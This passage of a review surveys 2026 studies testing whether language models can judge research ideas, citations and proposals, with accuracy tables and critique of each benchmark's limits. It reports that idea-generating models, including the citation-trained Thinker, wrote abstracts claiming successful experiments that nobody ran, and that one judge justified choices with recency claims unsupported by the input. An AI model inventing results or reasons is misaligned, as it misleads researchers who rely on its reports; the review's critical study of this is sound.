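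To look for other shortcuts, they had a language model suggest how the methods the system chose differed from the ones it rejected. They kept 289 of these features, such as being more specialised or using more advanced mathematics. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the winning method had more of the feature, and 68.5% of the time when it didn't. The system seems to rely on such features somewhat, but it still gets most pairs right when the losing method has more of the feature.

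The risk is greater in the test that Mule and colleagues built. They took 11,488 pairs of methods from the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a website that listed the best results on each benchmark, and kept 869 for testing. Each label covers a single benchmark, so it doesn't combine results that may conflict. But the two methods in a pair can be published years apart, and leaderboard scores tend to rise over time, so knowing which method is newer helps a lot. The test methods also come from the same years as the training methods, so this isn't strictly a test of forecasting.

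After training, Qwen3-8B scored 77.1% on these pairs, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training. This suggests a judge for a narrow task can be small and cheap. However, nearly all the trained versions favoured newer methods on the pairs with the largest differences in score. One version, which had learned to give reasons, often justified its choice by claiming the method was more recent, although the descriptions gave no dates.

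That version did best when Mule and colleagues tried their models on other material, scoring 67.5% on the pairs from Wen and colleagues. On 705 recent pairs from fields outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored 49%, down from 71% on the original test. GPT-5 scored 46% on the same pairs, so they may be harder for any judge. Both scores are well above the 25% expected from fresh guesses, but a laboratory in another field couldn't count on a score near 77%.

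Unpublished experiments avoid publication's bias towards new methods that beat their baselines. Wen and colleagues tested their system on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out in the study by Si and colleagues. They paired each idea with its baseline and removed ties, which left 33 pairs. The system was right on 21, or 63.6%, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 78%. A judge that always picked the baseline would have had the same score if 21 of the new ideas had lost, but Wen and colleagues don't say how many did.

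### Experiments that AI systems ran

AI agents now run so many experiments that testers no longer need to rely on published papers. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 895 programs that agents wrote for 26 machine-learning competitions. Pairing programs from the same competition and removing ambiguous pairs left 18,438 pairs. The programs did not have to be good enough to publish, and neither program in a pair was the method a paper was promoting.

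The judges saw the task, both programs and a written analysis of the data. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, compared with 50% for guessing and 50.8% for always choosing the more complex program. In a comparison of inputs, accuracy was 61.3% with the analysis and 56.7% without it. An analysis of the wrong data was no better than none, so the judge was apparently using facts about the data as well as general impressions of the code.

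When Zheng and colleagues ran the programs and compared their scores on validation data, the program with the higher score did better on the final test only 72.2% of the time. The judge's accuracy from reading was 61.5%, so reading improved on guessing by about half as much as running the programs did, and it took seconds instead of hours. Reading was less useful for picking a winner from a longer list. With five programs to choose from, the judge found the best one 31% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

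Newer models seem to do better, though on a different test. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose and carry out changes to working programs for eight small competition tasks. Five models then read each proposed change and its code, and predicted the new score. Across 269 changes, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so 76% of the time.

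The models were worse at predicting the size of a change. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the actual changes, so they explained about half of the variance. All five models underestimated the big changes. Accuracy also varied a lot by task. GPT-6 Astra explained 81% of the variance on one task and 2% on another, a difference that a laboratory would miss if it looked only at the average.

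These figures may be too optimistic for a laboratory choosing among its own best ideas. To get both good and bad results, Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to improve the score and the other half to be plausible but make it worse. Someone who knew only which request had produced each change could have predicted whether the score would rise or fall up to about 74% of the time. The judges didn't have this information, but they may often have been able to infer it from the change itself. Ideas that were all meant to succeed would have less visible variation, which lowers the best accuracy that any judge of plans could reach.

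The study's results on execution are more reassuring. In a separate set of changes, two models each carried out the same 66 ideas and got nearly the same results for 58 of them. So the outcome of a small, precisely described change depends mostly on the idea rather than on who carries it out. That is less likely to be true of a three-month project in which people make many decisions along the way.

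### What a record of past experiments adds

A judge can do better if it knows how similar experiments turned out. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested how much this knowledge helps. They collected 2,653 records of experiments in nine research settings, each with its own starting model or system, measure of success and budget. The experiments had used about 172,000 hours on H100 chips. In five of the settings, Claude Opus 5 predicted the results of experiments it hadn't seen, first without records and then with records of other experiments from the same setting.

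The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual results. The last column is for a simple statistical method that looks up the most similar past experiments.

| Research setting | Claude without records | Claude with records | Looking up similar experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model from scratch | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Training a diffusion language model from scratch | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
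| Teaching a small model mathematics from a larger model's answers | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Training a model to code by trial and error | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Making a trained model run faster | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

Records helped more than a better model did. In the first setting, Wang and colleagues tried 13 models, and the worst model with records (0.64) did slightly better than the best model without records (0.62). More reasoning helped little, raising Claude's correlation without records from 0.61 to 0.65 at most.

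They also tested the judge as a filter that could choose three of 16 experiments. In all five settings, Claude without records lost less than random choice did by missing the best experiment, and adding records cut the loss by a further 58% on average. But in the setting where the goal was to make a model run faster, the lookup method lost even less than Claude with records. A laboratory with good records should therefore try the cheaper lookup method before paying for a language model.

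Records from other settings can help too, though less reliably. When Claude had records only from four other projects that trained language models from scratch, its average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73. The lookup method averaged only 0.36. In one case the proposed change was a variant of Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Similar changes had mostly helped in other projects, so the lookup method predicted an improvement. But this project already used Muon, and the change made the model worse. Claude had predicted almost exactly that result without any records.

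### Does prediction help a working agent?

A judge can predict results better than chance and still not help an agent that runs its own experiments. The agent's candidates may be so similar that it hardly matters which one it runs, or the agent may recover quickly from a bad choice. To find out whether the judge helps, researchers have to compare the same agent with and without it.

Zheng and colleagues added their judge to an agent that writes ten candidate programs at a time and runs only the most promising. On five scientific tasks, the modified agent matched the original agent's best results in about a sixth of the time, then did somewhat better. Five tasks are too few to establish how large the benefit usually is.

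*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test. Its judge, called a research preference model, works inside an agent that searches a tree of programs, much like the second AI Scientist system. At each step, the agent writes 15 modified versions of its best program so far. The judge compares these in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner. The judge is the same language model that writes the programs, without special training, but it can see earlier programs from the search and their scores.

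In a second version, the judge can also run small pilot experiments for about five minutes before it chooses, for example by training on part of the data or for fewer rounds. This time counts toward the agent's 24 hours.

Foster and colleagues ran the agent ten times on each of 20 tasks. On their scale, 0 is the worst result of any agent and 1 is the best published result when the benchmark came out.

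| How the agent chooses among the 15 versions | Average score after 24 hours | Hours to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 |
| By reading them | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| By reading them and running small pilots | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| By running all 15 in full, without counting the extra time | 0.748 | Not reported |

The last row shows roughly the most that better choices at this step could achieve. Reading alone closed about 42% of the gap between random choice and that limit, and pilots closed about 70%. The agent with pilots was slower at first because the pilots took time, but it later overtook the others.

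The measured improvement is only just statistically significant. On a randomly chosen task, a run with the judge scores higher than a run without it about 59% of the time in both versions. The 95% intervals start at 50.7% for reading alone and 50.2% for pilots, where 50% would mean no difference. Foster and colleagues also left out the time the language model spends reading. Including it lowers the first version's score only slightly, to 0.708.

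They had also tested the judges on 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs, where the better program was the one that led to the higher score later in the search. From reading alone, three leading models were right 65% to 67% of the time. Accuracy was 78.5% with five minutes of pilots and 84% with four hours, so most of the benefit came from the first five minutes. Some shortcuts made pilots misleading, especially leaving out the schedule that changes the learning rate during training, because some programs did well only with that schedule.

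Even an agent with a perfect judge might not want to run the predicted winner. *TasteVal* (2026) points out that a researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it, and can use the computing time for experiments with uncertain results. Running the likely winner makes sense for Foster and colleagues' agent, because it needs a working program at the end, but a group that wants to understand why models lose the ability to do arithmetic might learn more from an experiment whose result is uncertain.

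### Learning from results instead of reviews

Wen and colleagues trained their judge on which method had won, as did Mule and colleagues, while Wang and colleagues gave theirs records of experiments. The others asked general-purpose models to predict results or choose between programs. None of these judges learned to predict by reviewing papers, so their success shows that prospective judgment is possible when the goal is fixed, but not that a good reviewer would have this skill.

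The limited indirect evidence suggests that the skill doesn't carry over much. About two thirds of the experts that Wen and colleagues recruited had published on the topic they judged, and the rest had read widely about it, but as a group they did no better than chance. GPT-4.1 had presumably read many papers in training, yet it still improved a lot when it learned from past results. Neither finding is strong evidence, because the experts judged few pairs and the both-orders rule may have hidden some of GPT-4.1's initial skill. Wen and colleagues also didn't measure how well the experts or the model could review papers.

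Finished papers can still help train a judge of plans. Wen and colleagues hid the results and used them as the answers, whereas a reviewer treats the results as evidence of the paper's quality. A laboratory could do the same as Wen and colleagues with its own past experiments, including the failures that never became papers. This would test the judge on the kind of work it will have to choose among, which seems wise given how much accuracy varied between fields and tasks.

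Someone could test transfer directly by using the same papers twice. They would measure how well several automated reviewers score the finished papers, then remove the results and ask the same reviewers to predict which method in each paper won. If the best reviewers of finished papers also made the best predictions, that would be evidence of transfer to the narrow task of choosing between methods. The papers would have to be newer than the reviewers' training data, and enough of them would have to report a new method that lost.

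## Training a judge on citations and letting it guide new ideas

Predicting which method will score higher only helps once someone has chosen a goal and a way to measure success. Tong and colleagues took on a wider question by training a judge to predict which of two papers will have more influence, as measured by citations. They then used it to train a second model that proposes research ideas. Their work is a direct attempt at transfer, since they hope skill learned from published papers can guide research nobody has done yet.

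### From citation counts to a judge

Tong and colleagues drew their pairs, matched by subject and date, from 2.1 million papers that scientists had posted to a public archive through 2024. To leave out near-ties, they kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least eight and by at least 30% of the higher count. A paper with 40 citations could be paired with one that had 25 but not one that had 30. This gave them 720,341 pairs, 83% from physics and about 10% from computer science.

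Their judge, Scientific Judge, starts as an ordinary open language model. For each pair, it reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out its reasoning, and names the paper it predicts will have more citations. It answers each pair eight times, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The researchers don't specify which features of a paper it should look for.

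The table gives its accuracy under the both-orders rule, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Judge | 1,000 pairs from the training years | 904 pairs from 2025 | 611 pairs labelled by ICLR ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, before training | 58.1% | 64.7% | 65.3% |
| 4 billion parameters, after training | 77.3% | 80.9% | 79.4% |
| 30 billion parameters, before training | 69.7% | 71.7% | 76.8% |
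| 30 billion parameters, after training | 82.7% | 83.1% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, no special training | 81.6% | Not reported | Not reported |

The larger Judge leads OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking by only about one point, which could easily be luck with 1,000 pairs. GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science, at 87.5% to 83.5%, and behind in mathematics and physics. Still, matching GPT-5.4 is impressive for a fairly small model trained only on citation counts.

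The pairs in these tests are also easier than most real choices. In the main test, the papers in each pair were at least 32 citations apart, and the less cited one had at most half as many as the other. For the ICLR test, Tong and colleagues dropped the papers on which reviewers disagreed most or felt least confident, then kept only those in the top and bottom tenth of each year's ratings. The median gap was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, so large that few programme chairs would need help choosing between the papers. The Judge had never trained on ratings, so some of its skill did carry over from citations to peer review, though both are measures of finished papers.

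Famous authors and fashionable topics don't seem to explain the whole gain. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points when both papers came from the same computer scientist or when their topics were closely matched. It helped less in biology, which was missing from the training data. There, the larger Judge's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 70.6%.

### What the Judge could already know

An abstract usually contains a paper's main results, so the Judge could often see how the work had turned out. In one example Tong and colleagues print, it picked a report on Kimi k1.5, a language model, over a paper on formal verification, partly for the report's "stronger empirical claims", which included matching OpenAI's o1. In another, it picked Google's report on Gemini 2.5 over a paper on extracting information from text, partly for "brand power". Both answers were right. But a group choosing what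 to research has no results to compare, and brand power comes from who does the work rather than from the idea.

With older papers, the Judge could also use information about what happened after they were published. When it compared two physics papers from 2015, it wrote that other researchers had since tried one paper's method in many experiments and cited it in thousands of papers. The answer was correct, but it wasn't a forecast because it relied on events that had already happened.

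A stricter test used 194 pairs of papers from September to December 2025, after the underlying models had come out, so the models can't have read them in their original training. Tong and colleagues counted the papers' citations the following July. Training raised the larger model's accuracy on these pairs from 69.6% to 81.4%. This shows that the Judge can forecast how scientists will receive a finished paper over roughly its first year, which could help someone decide what to read or which new technique to build on. It doesn't show that the Judge could have picked the better paper from its plan, because the abstracts still included the results.

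### A tournament for new ideas

To train Scientific Thinker, Tong and colleagues gave a language model the titles and abstracts of 4,000 highly cited papers from 2025. For each paper, the model had to propose a follow-up idea, also in the form of a title and abstract. It wrote several ideas each time, and the Judge compared every idea with every other in a round-robin tournament. An idea's reward was its win rate:

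rᵢ = (1 / (G − 1)) × Σ s(i, j), summed over every other idea j

Here G is the number of ideas, and s(i, j) is 1 if the Judge picks idea i over idea j and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the starting paper is about models that lose their arithmetic, and the Thinker writes four ideas. The Judge then makes six comparisons, with these invented results:

| Idea | Wins against | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: mix in old training examples | B, C and D | 3/3 = 1 |
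| B: freeze part of the network | C | 1/3 |
| C: find out which components change | D | 1/3 |
| D: train a separate model for arithmetic | B | 1/3 |

Training compares each reward with the group's average, so it makes ideas like A more likely and ideas like the other three less likely. The average is always 1/2, because the four ideas share six wins and each has three matches. Four useless ideas therefore earn the same total reward as four excellent ones. The Thinker learns which of its ideas the Judge picks most often, but the reward doesn't reflect whether the whole group is bad.

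In the real training, each group had eight ideas, which required 28 comparisons. The rewards came from the smaller Judge, not the one that had matched GPT-5.4.

Tong and colleagues then had the Thinker and its untrained version each propose an idea for each of 400 papers, 200 from the months used in training and 200 from later in the year. Three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, voted on which idea had more potential. The table shows how often the Thinker won.

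| Thinker | Judge that set the rewards | Papers from January–July | Papers from August–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | Scientific Judge | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| 30 billion parameters | The same small model before citation training | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| 4 billion parameters | Scientific Judge | 76.5% | 76.0% |

If training had made no difference, the win rate would be about 50%. Training with a judge that had never been trained on citations raised it to 73.0% and 70.5%, about two thirds of the way from 50% to the full result. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on a language model's opinion of any kind, and the rest from citations.

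The larger Thinker also competed with the three voting models. Its ideas won 61% of the time against GPT-5.2's and 58.5% against GLM-5's, but only 43% against Gemini 3 Pro's. Each of these models voted on its own ideas, so any bias towards its own writing would have counted against the Thinker.

### Nobody ran the ideas

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test any of the ideas in experiments, so their evidence that the ideas are better consists entirely of language models' opinions. They defend the voting by noting that the same three models, voting together, picked the more cited paper in 84.4% of the Judge's test pairs. But those were published papers, and their abstracts generally reported results that the researchers had already obtained.

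The Thinker also includes results in its abstracts, but it made them up. In all three examples that Tong and colleagues print, both the trained and the untrained model describe successful experiments that nobody had run. One of the Thinker's abstracts describes a new way to reward exploration during training and reports that it found more correct answers in mathematics, coding and science, with no loss of precision.

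This undermines the Judge's skill. In a real abstract, a strong result is useful evidence because the authors had to obtain it. A language model can write one into any abstract without running an experiment, so the result no longer shows which idea is better. The voters can then judge only the topic, the method and the presentation. Gemini 3 Pro described the winning idea on exploration as "better-branded" than its rival, which is a poor reason to run an experiment, even if it is a fair reason to expect citations.

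The voters also predicted which paper would have more citations, as the Judge had during training. Using different models shows that the Thinker didn't just learn the quirks of one small judge. But it could have learned biases that all four models share, such as one toward broad frameworks with catchy names. In the study by Si and colleagues, even human experts preferred a model's ideas to people's until the ideas were carried out.

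A similar experiment on the Thinker could be done with 40 projects, slightly fewer than Si and colleagues completed. Carrying out both models' ideas for 20 randomly chosen papers would give about an 80% chance of detecting the Thinker's advantage if its ideas really won 80% of the time.

### Taking the results away

*TastyBench* tested whether language models could predict citations from a paper's idea, without seeing its results. It started with papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for language models. It kept the 38 that improved the training algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning, and ranked them by citations gained per month over 15 months. A language model reduced each abstract to its core idea, leaving out the results. Other models then compared the ideas in pairs, producing a second ranking to check against the citation ranking.

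Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally ineffective at this with all three prompts. Longer summaries of the methods didn't help much either. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro read the papers' full introductions and methods sections, which often discuss the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the real one. Since technical detail alone had helped little, seeing the results may well account for much of that improvement.

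The difference between the two tests' results doesn't establish that the Judge's skill depends on reading a paper's results, because the tests differ in several other ways. *TastyBench* used models with no training on citations. All its papers were on one narrow topic and had at least 20 citations, so the models couldn't gain much by recognising a popular subject or a paper that nobody would read. The models also had to rank close cases that Tong and colleagues would have discarded. With only 38 papers, chance alone can produce a correlation anywhere between about −0.32 and 0.32, so the test could easily miss a modest skill.

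Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, trained a judge on citations with the results removed from the papers, a combination neither of the others had tried. They had a language model reduce each computer science paper to a research goal and an idea, with instructions to exclude the findings. The judge had to place each paper in one of five classes, from less than about one citation every three years to at least 40 a year.

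| | Tong and colleagues | *TastyBench* | Kale and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge reads | Title, abstract and date | Summary of the idea | Research goal and idea |
| Results included? | Often | No | Mostly not |
| Trained on citations? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Papers in the test | Same subject and period, far apart in citations | One narrow topic, all with at least 20 citations | All of computer science, from ignored to famous |
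| Size of the test | 1,000 pairs | 38 papers | 7,496 papers |
| Outcome | 82.7% of pairs right | Models about equally ineffective | 48.0% in the right class |

Guessing would put about 20% of the papers in the right class, and GPT-5 got 27.7% right without special training. The trained judge's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.756 with the real classes, compared with 0.402 for GPT-5. So a judge can learn to predict citations without seeing most results, at least across a wide range of papers.

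I doubt that much of the 0.756 reflects taste. The NeurIPS reviewers of 2014, who had read whole papers, managed only 0.16 when they forecast the impact of accepted papers, though those papers were far more alike than the ones in this test, which had nearly equal numbers from each class. The judge may also have learned which topics attract citations. Kale and colleagues criticise the earlier Judge for its sensitivity to popular topics, but each paper in their data supplies one goal and one idea, so their judge can also do well by recognising a popular goal. They also didn't split the papers by date, so a judge trained on papers from 2020 can learn which subjects became popular that year, an advantage with other 2020 papers that it wouldn't have with next year's.

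They also used their judge to train a generator of ideas. Three GPT models rated whether each new idea was impactful by comparing it with the idea in a real paper on the same goal. Training raised the share of impactful ideas from 3.5% to 19.9% according to GPT-5.1, and from 52.6% to 81.8% according to GPT-4.1. The share rose with all three evaluators, but its size differed greatly between them. Again, nobody carried out the ideas. One of them, for detecting faked faces, includes a claim of "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although the training descriptions were supposed to leave out results.

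### Learning from journals

Like citations, journal placement is a record of what scientists value. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used it to train judges. They turned articles from eight fields into short pitches that kept the research question and theory but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. They measured taste by whether a model could place a pitch in the right one of four tiers of journal prestige.

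After training on a few thousand pitches per field, the best model was right 55.0% of the time in public administration and 85.5% in psychology, with the other fields in between. Random guessing would score 25%. In management, Gong and colleagues recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, whose majority vote was right on 41.6% of the pitches that didn't end in a tie. The best model scored 59.2% on the full set. Eleven leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1%.

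A pitch like this is close to the open question that a research group starts with, so the result is encouraging for the widest kind of choice. But the researchers behind the articles already knew their results when they wrote up the question and theory, and may have adjusted both to fit. The editors who accepted the articles had also read the results. The models therefore learned to predict from the question how editors had judged the whole paper.

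Gong and colleagues stress that individual reviewers barely agree with one another, which ought to make a journal's decisions hard to predict from a short pitch. The models may therefore have scored well by learning something steadier than quality, such as the topics and vocabulary each journal favours. Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models would have noticed such surface clues, yet they scored near chance. I don't find this convincing, because a model first has to learn which clues go with which tier, and the training examples would teach it that. Testing the models on journals absent from their training would help show whether this is what happened.

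### Using hindsight only in training

A judge of plans can learn from what happened later without seeing it when making a choice, like the judge that Wen and colleagues trained on hidden results. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use later evidence more broadly in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, mostly for research on quantum computing and related subjects.

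One model, the student, reads only a proposal and scores it on six criteria, including novelty and importance. Another model, the teacher, can also read what came afterwards, such as results, later papers and citations. When the student makes a mistake, the teacher revises the student's written instructions. For example, if the student gave a proposal a high novelty score based only on its claim to be new, the teacher might add an instruction to require more evidence. A screening step rejects any revision that reveals what happened afterwards, and a revision stays only if it improves the student's judgments of proposals it hasn't seen. The same process trains the student to pick the better of two proposals.

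In one comparison, the student picked the better proposal 66.7% of the time when its teacher could see the later evidence and 53.3% when it couldn't. This is weak support for the idea that hindsight helps. The reported scores are all multiples of one thirtieth, so the test probably had about 30 pairs, and the gap would be four pairs. Also, the panel that decided which proposal counted as better was made up of language models that had read the later evidence.

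Fan and colleagues then adapted the student to individual researchers, treating taste as whatever each one prefers. Seven quantum algorithms researchers each compared 15 pairs of proposals for training and ten for testing. The adapted student scored 0.693 under the both-orders rule, with more weight on choices the researcher felt sure of. Adapting the Judge that Tong and colleagues had trained on citations instead gave 0.644, and a judge that assesses proposals against a rubric scored 0.667. With 70 test pairs in all, these differences amount to only a few answers. The student had already scored 0.680 before this adaptation, so learning each person's taste added almost nothing on average.

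Twenty researchers also tried the system for exploring proposals. They were more likely to open, refine or adopt its suggestions than those of a model that simply read their earlier choices. That is useful in a search tool, but it doesn't show that the researchers chose better projects.

### Are citations a good target?

The best argument for using citations is that they let us compare work with different aims. No benchmark can rank a theorem against a dataset, but scientists cite the work they use in their own papers. A citation count also combines the decisions of many people over several years, while a conference paper may have only three or four reviewers, and it takes almost no effort to collect. The Judge also did well on peer-review ratings, so it has probably learned something more general about what scientists value in papers.

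However, citations measure how much attention a paper gets, while someone choosing a direction needs to know what would be lost if nobody pursued it. Suppose 40 groups work on exploration in reinforcement learning and two work on preventing the loss of arithmetic. A competent paper on exploration might get 80 citations because so many groups have to discuss related work, but one of the other 39 would soon have written something similar. A paper on lost arithmetic might get only ten citations but save its readers months of work that nobody else was going to do. A judge trained on citations would favour the exploration paper, and if many laboratories used such a judge, they would crowd into the same subjects.

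Gong and colleagues object that citations come years after the decision about what to research and depend on a journal's prestige and the authors' networks, neither of which is a merit of the idea. Citations also depend on the result, and a project that fails may leave no paper to cite. The test on the newest papers had to use citations from only the first year or so, which further favors a method that others can copy next week over a finding that takes them five years to appreciate.

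Developers can address some of these problems by comparing papers only within a topic, as Tong and colleagues partly did, and by removing results from what the judge reads. But they can't recover citations for the projects that failed. A laboratory could still use a citation-trained judge to estimate how many people would care about an answer, provided it removes any claimed results first. It would do better to use a judge trained on experimental outcomes to predict whether the method will work, and a literature search and a few phone calls to find out whether anyone else is about to do the same thing.

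## Testing the choice between proposals, follow-up experiments and problems

Citations show how scientists received a paper, but researchers planning their next project have to choose among options that nobody has written up yet. In 2026, several groups tested language models on such choices, which ranged from how to proceed partway through an assigned task to what a whole field should work on next year. Testers can use measured results to judge the narrow choices, but for the wide ones they mostly have to rely on what other researchers prefer.

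### Forks inside a task

In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) build test questions from forks, the points where AI agents tried two different directions on the same task. Some forks come from two attempts that started alike and then diverged. Others come from a single attempt in which the agent took one direction, ran into a failure and switched to another that worked. A model reads the task and the record up to the fork, then chooses between the two directions without seeing what happened next. The direction that led to the better outcome counts as right. Each question compares two directions that an agent actually tried, which is rare in tests of research choices.

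Their benchmark, Taste-Bench, has 502 questions, 112 from machine-learning research and the rest from software engineering. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best of 14 models, averaging 59.7% across the two subjects under the both-orders rule, where guessing afresh each time would score 25%. The models averaged 62.3% when the record already contained a fact that ruled out one direction, but only 21.0% when the deciding evidence came from further work after the fork. Letting two of the models reason for longer changed their accuracy by about two points at most. This fits the idea that judges of plans face a ceiling, since more reasoning can't supply evidence that doesn't exist yet.

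The way Pan and colleagues chose their questions lowers these scores in one way and raises them in another. When a fork comes from an agent that reversed its first choice, that choice is always the wrong answer, so a model that tends to make similar choices is at a disadvantage. But they kept a question only if several models given the full record all agreed with the label, which removed forks where the outcome was unclear even afterwards. A laboratory will face many such forks.

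Two reviewers also checked a sample of 100 questions. After reading what happened in each direction, they agreed with the label in 170 of their 172 clear judgments. This check is weaker than it sounds, because people tend to think better of a decision when they know it led to success.

### A series of experiments on a given problem

A fork is a single decision, but a research project involves many, and a researcher can recover from a bad one. *TasteVal* measures how well a model does over a whole series of decisions. Each of its eight tasks gives the model a problem in AI research and a score to improve. The model describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model reads the results before proposing the next one. All the models use the same coding agent, so differences in their results should come mainly from how they choose and interpret experiments.

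Twenty-four human experts also took part, at least two per task, with the same coding agent and the same budget of 40 hours on one H100 chip. The main measure is a multiplier that compares how much computing time the model and the best expert on a task need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It therefore used computing time better than the best expert, although the size of its lead is uncertain. Its runs cost about $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

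The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the expert's, ignoring computing time, have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

The tasks suit a researcher who learns from quick feedback, because scoring a solution typically takes less than ten minutes and involves little noise. When the developers withheld the scoring method and the validation scores on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts didn't attempt this version, so we can't tell whether their results would have fallen as much. But many research groups have no clean score to guide them, and these results suggest that a model's lead over experts could shrink a lot there.

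In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, whose multiplier was about 1.7, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Telling a real gain from noise is a large part of reviewing an empirical paper, so a model may choose experiments fairly well and still judge results carelessly.

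*TasteVal* acknowledges that it doesn't cover the choice of a problem. None of the 540 model submissions labelled for originality had a structural component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so the tasks may not call for much originality.

### Choosing between proposals

No single score can rank proposals with different aims, so Baig and colleagues used experts' preferences. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals, with four assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored the proposals again.

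Before discussion, two researchers who each preferred one proposal to another agreed on which was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The table shows how agreement changed with discussion and with the first researcher's confidence. Each comparison is with someone from the other discussion pair, so agreement can't have risen just because one partner persuaded the other.

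| Stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Overall agreement fell slightly after discussion, and the rise to 68% appears only among judgments that researchers felt sure of after talking. Perhaps the researchers learned from the conversations which of their opinions to trust. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so a second opinion without the conversation didn't have the same effect. However, the 68% is based on only 65 comparisons, and the difference between 59% and 68% could easily be due to chance.

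Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort 129 disagreements by cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a short conversation can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and 21% from different views about how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count. An experiment could resolve a disagreement about facts, but researchers who weigh those criteria differently may still disagree after seeing the result.

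Keeping only confident, clear-cut judgments, and limiting how often any proposal could appear, left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these labels about 77% of the time. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model that does well is partly predicting that person's taste.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy of the 19 models tested, at 60%. Baig and colleagues put the interval around each model's score at roughly ten points either way, so even this result barely differs from guessing. The 19 scores average 52%, with a standard deviation of about five points, much like the scores 19 people would get by tossing a coin for each of the 92 pairs. The best of those 19 people would score about 60% on average. This comparison is rough because the models resemble one another and some proposals appear in several pairs. Fable 5's accuracy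 did rise from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the most, which hints at real skill.

Baig and colleagues also report that Fable 5 was 69% accurate on the 74 of the 92 pairs whose proposals answer different questions. Its accuracy on the other 18 can't be worked out from this figure and the 60% overall. The 60% combines two versions of the test, one that showed the model the question behind each proposal and one that didn't, while the 69% comes from only one of them. The last row of the table combines the rows above it, weighted by number of pairs.

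| Pairs | Fable 5 with the question shown | Fable 5 with the question hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 74 pairs answering different questions | 69% | 61% |
| 18 pairs answering the same question | 31% | 47% |
| All 92 pairs | 62% | 58% |

With the question visible, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 31% of the pairs that shared a question. Other researchers agreed with the labels on 82% of these pairs, so the labels aren't unusually noisy. The models were told to judge each proposal on its merits, as the researchers did, rather than on how directly it answered the question. But when both proposals answered the same question, the models often based their choice on directness anyway. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 points. There were only 18 pairs, so the gain may partly be luck, but a laboratory that collects several plans for one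 question could easily try the judge with and without the question.

The models' preferences also seemed to depend on different qualities from the researchers'. When Baig and colleagues asked five models separately which proposal in each pair was more novel, the answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51. But they had almost no consistent relation to the models' own preferences, which followed their judgements of importance. The models could apparently identify a quality that the researchers preferred, but it had little effect on their own choices. It is unclear whether novelty should have counted for more, since experts' novelty scores for plans in the study by Si and colleagues didn't hold up after the plans were carried out.

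Nobody has carried out the proposals in this benchmark, so a model that disagrees with the researchers might sometimes be right. People can also disagree widely with each other about proposals, as an informal trial in December 2025 showed. Baig and colleagues generated 40 proposals with an earlier system, picked the two they thought best, and entered them anonymously in a real selection round alongside proposals by people. The selectors ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last.

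### Ranking one's own follow-up experiments

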